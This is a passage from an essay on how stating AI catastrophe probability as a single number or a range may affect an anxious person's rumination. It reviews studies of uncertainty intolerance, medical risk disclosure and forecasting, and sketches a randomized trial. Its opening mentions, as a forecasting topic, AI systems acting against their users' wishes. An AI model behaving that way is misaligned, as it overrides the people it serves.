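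AIRO's more original feature is a set of questions about lesser harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe losses like these and might learn something from them about the larger risks. If AI incidents kept happening despite very low forecasts from the models, it would be reasonable to trust the models' 0.47% estimate less.

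It is difficult to say how much less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI models now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. Among human forecasters, near-term accuracy was not associated with either higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The lesser harms will also tend to occur together, because the same advances in AI drive many of them. A hundred questions about them may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions, and even 400 independent questions would only just distinguish 10% from 16%.

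The engineer could keep a small version of AIRO for herself by writing down her probabilities for twenty things AI might do in the next year, then scoring them. She would learn whether the things she calls 10% happen about one time in ten or more like one time in three. She still wouldn't know whether 10% is right for 2050, but she would learn more than she could by going over the 10% again.

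## Whether giving up a fixed number reduces rumination

If the engineer keeps rethinking her 10% estimate, the cause may be her habit of rethinking it rather than the form of the estimate. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people who fear a catastrophe to state its probability in different forms and then measured their rumination. The closest evidence comes from research on how people cope with uncertainty and from studies of people who were waiting for news about a disease or had just received it.

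### Measuring rumination

Ehring, Zetsche and colleagues (2011), in *The Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ)*, define repetitive negative thinking as thinking about one's problems or bad experiences that is repetitive, at least partly intrusive and hard to stop. People who do it also find it unproductive and find that it leaves little room for other thoughts. The questionnaire has 15 statements, such as "I keep asking myself questions without finding an answer", which people rate from 0 (never) to 4 (almost always). Patients with depression scored about 38 out of 60 on average, and people without a disorder about 28.

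None of the questionnaire's statements mentions a topic, so it works equally well for someone who dwells on AI and someone who dwells on a divorce. But if the engineer stopped dwelling on AI and started dwelling on her mortgage, her score might not change. A study of p(doom) would also need to ask about AI.

In Han's experiments, as in most research on how risks are stated, people rated only once how worried they would feel. Researchers can't use a single rating to distinguish someone who is very worried for five minutes and then forgets about it from someone who ruminates, feeling mildly worried forty times a day.

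Relying on memory is also a problem. Rosenkranz, Takano and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing repetitive negative thinking in daily life* that people tend to overestimate past emotions and pain. They cite a study in which questionnaires about people's general tendency to worry explained only 24% of the variation in their worry in daily life. They instead sent people eight phone notifications a day for two weeks, each asking what was on their mind at that moment and whether they were stuck on it. Data from 120 people suggested that five notifications a day for ten days would capture most of the same information with less bother. The researchers also asked how long people had been thinking about it, but left that question out of their analysis because participants found it hard to answer.

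Rumination also rises and falls by itself. When 186 people filled in Ehring's questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.69. If scores vary about as much as they did among people without a disorder, someone who starts 20 points above average will typically be only 14 points above it a month later, without doing anything. People tend to try a new method when they feel worst. The engineer could replace "10%" with a range during a bad month, see her score fall by six points and wrongly credit the range. She therefore can't easily test on herself whether using a range reduces rumination.

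### How a range might help

A range could stop the engineer from trying to decide whether the risk is 9% or 12%, because it includes both numbers.

It could also give her fewer reasons to react to the news. In *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health* (2025), Kesner and colleagues argue that people follow the news about global threats largely to reduce their uncertainty, but that heavy exposure prolongs their stress, so they worry and read more. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* describes a similar pattern in health, where people who can't bear uncertainty ruminate and then search compulsively for medical information. Some people who are frightened of AI look up one expert's p(doom) after another, but experts' figures run from below 0.1% to above 90%, so another search is unlikely to resolve their uncertainty.

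Suppose that each of seven news stories raises the odds of catastrophe by a fifth. The first moves the engineer from 10% to about 12%, and all seven together take her to about 28%. If she keeps a single number, she has seven occasions to revise it. If her range is "5% to 30%", she might not revise it at all. (Strictly, the stories should move both ends of the range too, but she may not bother.)

The example also shows the danger, since her risk has nearly tripled without her noticing. She could avoid this by reviewing her estimate on fixed dates. But she could do the same with a single number, such as "about 10%, and I'll look at it again in March." If switching to a range did reduce her rumination, it might be because she stopped recalculating, which she could do without a range.

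A range also has two ends to ruminate about. Someone who can't stop asking whether the risk is 9% or 12% may start asking whether the upper end should be 30% or 35%.

### People who can't stand not knowing

In *Intolerance of Uncertainty as a Transdiagnostic Mechanism of Psychological Difficulties*, Rosser (2018) describes the trait "intolerance of uncertainty" as difficulty enduring the experience of not knowing. People with a lot of it go to great lengths to avoid or get rid of uncertainty. If the engineer is one of them, a range might make things worse by reminding her how little she knows.

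People who are less tolerant of uncertainty tend to worry more and have lower mood. Gentes and Ruscio (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the relation of intolerance of uncertainty to symptoms*, found that the trait had an average correlation of 0.57 with symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder, whose main feature is excessive worry, and 0.53 with depression. In a larger meta-analysis of 181 studies and 52,402 people, McEvoy, Hyett and colleagues (2019) found an average correlation of 0.51 with symptoms of various disorders. Osmanagaoglu, Creswell and Dodd (2017), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty, Anxiety, and Worry in Children and Adolescents*, found a strong correlation with worry in young people too.

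These are substantial correlations, but most of the studies measured the trait and the symptoms at the same time, so anxiety might make uncertainty harder to bear rather than the reverse. *Intolerance of uncertainty fuels depressive symptoms through rumination* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 321 people over two months and found that rumination statistically accounted for the link between the trait and depression. This fits the idea that people who hate uncertainty ruminate about it and become depressed as a result, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

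Experiments can test whether intolerance of uncertainty causes worry or the reverse. In *Intolerance of Uncertainty*, Mosca, Lauriola and Carleton (2016) asked students to name something bad that might happen to them and to think through its possible consequences. The students then read statements designed to make them either more or less tolerant of uncertainty. The statements changed their tolerance in both studies, which had 43 and 169 participants. According to Rosser, students made less tolerant worried more than the others in the larger study but not in the smaller one.

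Rosser's review covers 15 studies that either changed people's intolerance of uncertainty or tracked whether it changed before their symptoms did. The evidence that this intolerance causes symptoms was strongest for anxiety, but the results were inconsistent.

The students in Mosca's experiment were thinking about an event they had chosen themselves, which makes it more relevant to p(doom) than most experiments. But the researchers changed how the students felt about uncertainty without changing how they stated a probability. If anything, the result suggests that the engineer's attitude to uncertainty matters more than whether she says "10%" or "5% to 30%".

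People who can't stand not knowing wouldn't necessarily prefer a single number. A range makes the uncertainty about the odds explicit. "10%" hides that uncertainty but still doesn't tell them whether everyone will die, which is the question they care about. They may find both forms unbearable and be satisfied only by 0% or 100%.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is an essay by a parent who already puts the chance of survival at perhaps 3% or 5%. The parent describes "a temptation to increase one's P(doom)", because being certain of disaster would feel easier than staying unsure, and bad news might hurt less if they had no hope left. They add that depression makes predictions gloomier, so rumination could raise the estimate, which could then cause more rumination. The parent resists the temptation because they think people shouldn't change their beliefs to feel better. One person's experience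 can't show how common this temptation is, but it illustrates how intolerance of uncertainty can distort a single number as well as make a range unpleasant.

### Waiting for a result

Stress in the snake game peaked when players were least sure whether they would get a shock, but each round lasted only seconds. Medical studies have followed people through much longer periods of uncertainty.

A child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in a Canadian testing program for a year. Thirty-seven learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, 58 learned that it was lower, and 40 had the same risk as before. Everyone received counseling.

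| Result | Change from before the test | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Less distress at every follow-up | Less depression and higher well-being than the "no change" group |
| Higher risk | No significant change, but distress and depression fell slightly over the year | Less depression and higher well-being than the "no change" group |
| No change | Lower well-being at every follow-up | |

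In a study by Wiggins and colleagues, people who had received bad news were doing better after a year than people who had received no result. Uncertainty may be harder to live with than a bad answer. But the researchers grouped people by their results instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The people without a result had also entered a program that offered one. Their well-being fell even though their risk had not changed, which could reflect disappointment as much as uncertainty.

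The finding has no direct equivalent for AI, because no test can tell people whether a catastrophe will happen. The engineer is still in the position of the people without an answer, whether she says "10%" or "5% to 30%". If she raised her estimate to 99% to feel settled, she would be claiming a certainty that no test had given her.

*Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates* is a British study by French, Southworth and colleagues (2018). It compared women who had received an estimate by letter with others who were still waiting for theirs, usually more than two years after their assessment. The letters put each woman in a category, such as "moderate risk", which meant a 5% to 8% chance of breast cancer over ten years.

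Women still waiting for their estimate were more anxious than those who had it. About 20% of those waiting scored above a threshold for possible anxiety disorder, compared with about 11% of those with an estimate. Women who learned that they were at moderate risk were about as anxious as those still waiting. But women with an estimate scored slightly higher on cancer worry, at about 12.8 compared with 12.4 on a scale from 6 to 24.

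The two results are compatible because the anxiety scale measures how a woman feels now, while the worry scale includes questions about how often she has thought about her chances of getting cancer. A letter might leave her calmer and still make her think about her risk. For the engineer, the worry scale's questions about frequency are closer to rumination, which a study that measured only anxiety would have missed.

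Neither difference is strong evidence. French and colleagues didn't randomize the women, and only 36% returned the questionnaire. One of the groups with estimates was also about ten years older on average than the group still waiting.

Randomized trials are a better test of what information does. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) includes 13 trials that measured worry, anxiety or fear about cancer. Ten found no significant change and three found a reduction. In all three, women also received counseling, ranging from a ten-minute talk at a clinic to four weekly two-hour sessions. Talking to someone may have helped more than learning the number, although another trial that gave women a ten-minute phone call found no effect on worry.

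Later evidence is less reassuring. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women's Decision-Making* (2025) combined two trials of websites that tailored their information to a woman's risk of breast cancer. The tailored websites slightly increased worry compared with usual care or an ordinary website. So personal risk information doesn't usually seem to cause much lasting worry, but it can cause some.

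Most of this research compares having an estimate with not having one, but the engineer already has her own and is thinking of rewriting it. Two of the studies that Bayne and colleagues reviewed are closer to her situation, because they gave different groups of women a single number, a range or both. Unlike Han's participants, these women read about their own risk, though a statistical model had estimated it. The review reports no difference between the formats in how well the women recalled what they read, but it doesn't compare the formats' effects on worry.

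The review also shows that people can repeat a number without believing it. Across three studies, 87% of people could repeat the risk they had just read. But in one of these studies, fewer than one in five of the women who remembered their estimate correctly believed that their own risk was within half a percentage point of it. About seven in ten thought their risk was higher. The engineer chose her own 10%, so she may find it easier to believe. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that people who write down a new form of their estimate believe it.

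### A trial that could settle it

Researchers have often measured repetitive negative thinking in treatment trials. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covers 55 randomized trials with 4,970 participants. Researchers therefore already have the methods needed to test how different ways of stating p(doom) affect rumination.

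Suppose researchers recruit people who have a p(doom) and think about it most days. Everyone first privately states a single number. The researchers then randomly assign people to restate their belief as a single number, a range, a set of conditional estimates or a phrase. The single-number group also does some rewriting, so that all four groups put in similar effort. For eight weeks, people use their new statement whenever the question comes to mind.

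The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A common target is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which on Ehring's questionnaire would be about four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference between two groups at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The trial compares the range, the conditional estimates and the phrase each with the single number. Any of these three comparisons could produce a false alarm, so the trial needs a stricter significance level and more people. But adjusting for each person's starting score removes much of the variation, which reduces the number of people needed. The table assumes that scores eight weeks apart have a correlation of 0.69, the same as Ehring and colleagues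 found for scores four weeks apart.

| Analysis | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison at the 5% level | 175 | 700 |
| Stricter level to allow for three comparisons | 233 | 932 |
| Stricter level, adjusted for starting scores | 122 | 488 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, the last design has to start with about 610.

Even an effect of 0.3 may be optimistic. *Worry and rumination as a transdiagnostic target in young people*, a meta-analysis of treatments, found effects of about that size on worry and rumination, and about 0.6 on broader measures of repetitive negative thinking. Rewriting one sentence is unlikely to do as much as a course of treatment. To detect an effect of 0.1, the trial would need nine times as many people as it would to detect 0.3.

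The researchers should also vary how often people can revise their estimates. Within each group, half could revise whenever they liked and half only on a set date. If people with a set date ruminated less whichever form of estimate they used, the reduction would come from leaving the estimate alone.

Participants would fill in Ehring's questionnaire at the start and the end, and answer five phone notifications a day for ten days in each period. The researchers should use the notifications to ask whether the same thoughts keep coming back, without mentioning AI, because fifty reminders of extinction could themselves cause rumination. Separate questions at the end could cover AI, perceived likelihood and how often people had looked up other estimates. The researchers would also measure intolerance of uncertainty at the start, since a range might help people who tolerate uncertainty well and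 harm those who don't. Participants will know which form they are using, so the researchers should ask them beforehand how much they expect it to help.

At the end, everyone would again state a single number, so the researchers could check whether a phrase such as "unlikely" had calmed people only by lowering their estimates.

The trial could test accuracy with twenty questions that resolve within the eight weeks, such as whether a legislature will pass a certain AI bill, since nobody can grade these estimates of catastrophe risk. People would answer each one in their assigned form and then give a single probability, which the researchers would grade with the Brier score.

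Before the trial begins, the researchers would have to make a value judgment about how much accuracy they were willing to lose for the sake of comfort. One reasonable limit is an increase of 0.01 in the average score, which is the increase expected from misstating every probability by ten percentage points. That would be a large error for an event with a 10% chance, so others might prefer a limit of 0.0025, which corresponds to five points.

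A form should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss in accuracy is below the limit. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. Suppose people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is a guess. If a form causes no loss, the trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 0.01. For the limit of 0.0025, it would need more than 6,000 per group.

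The accuracy test could therefore require a much bigger trial than the rumination test. Asking more questions would reduce the number of people needed, because each person's average would depend less on luck. With eighty questions instead of twenty, about 100 people per group might be enough for the looser limit. The extra questions should probably be about elections or the weather, since eighty questions about AI would give worried people much more to ruminate about.
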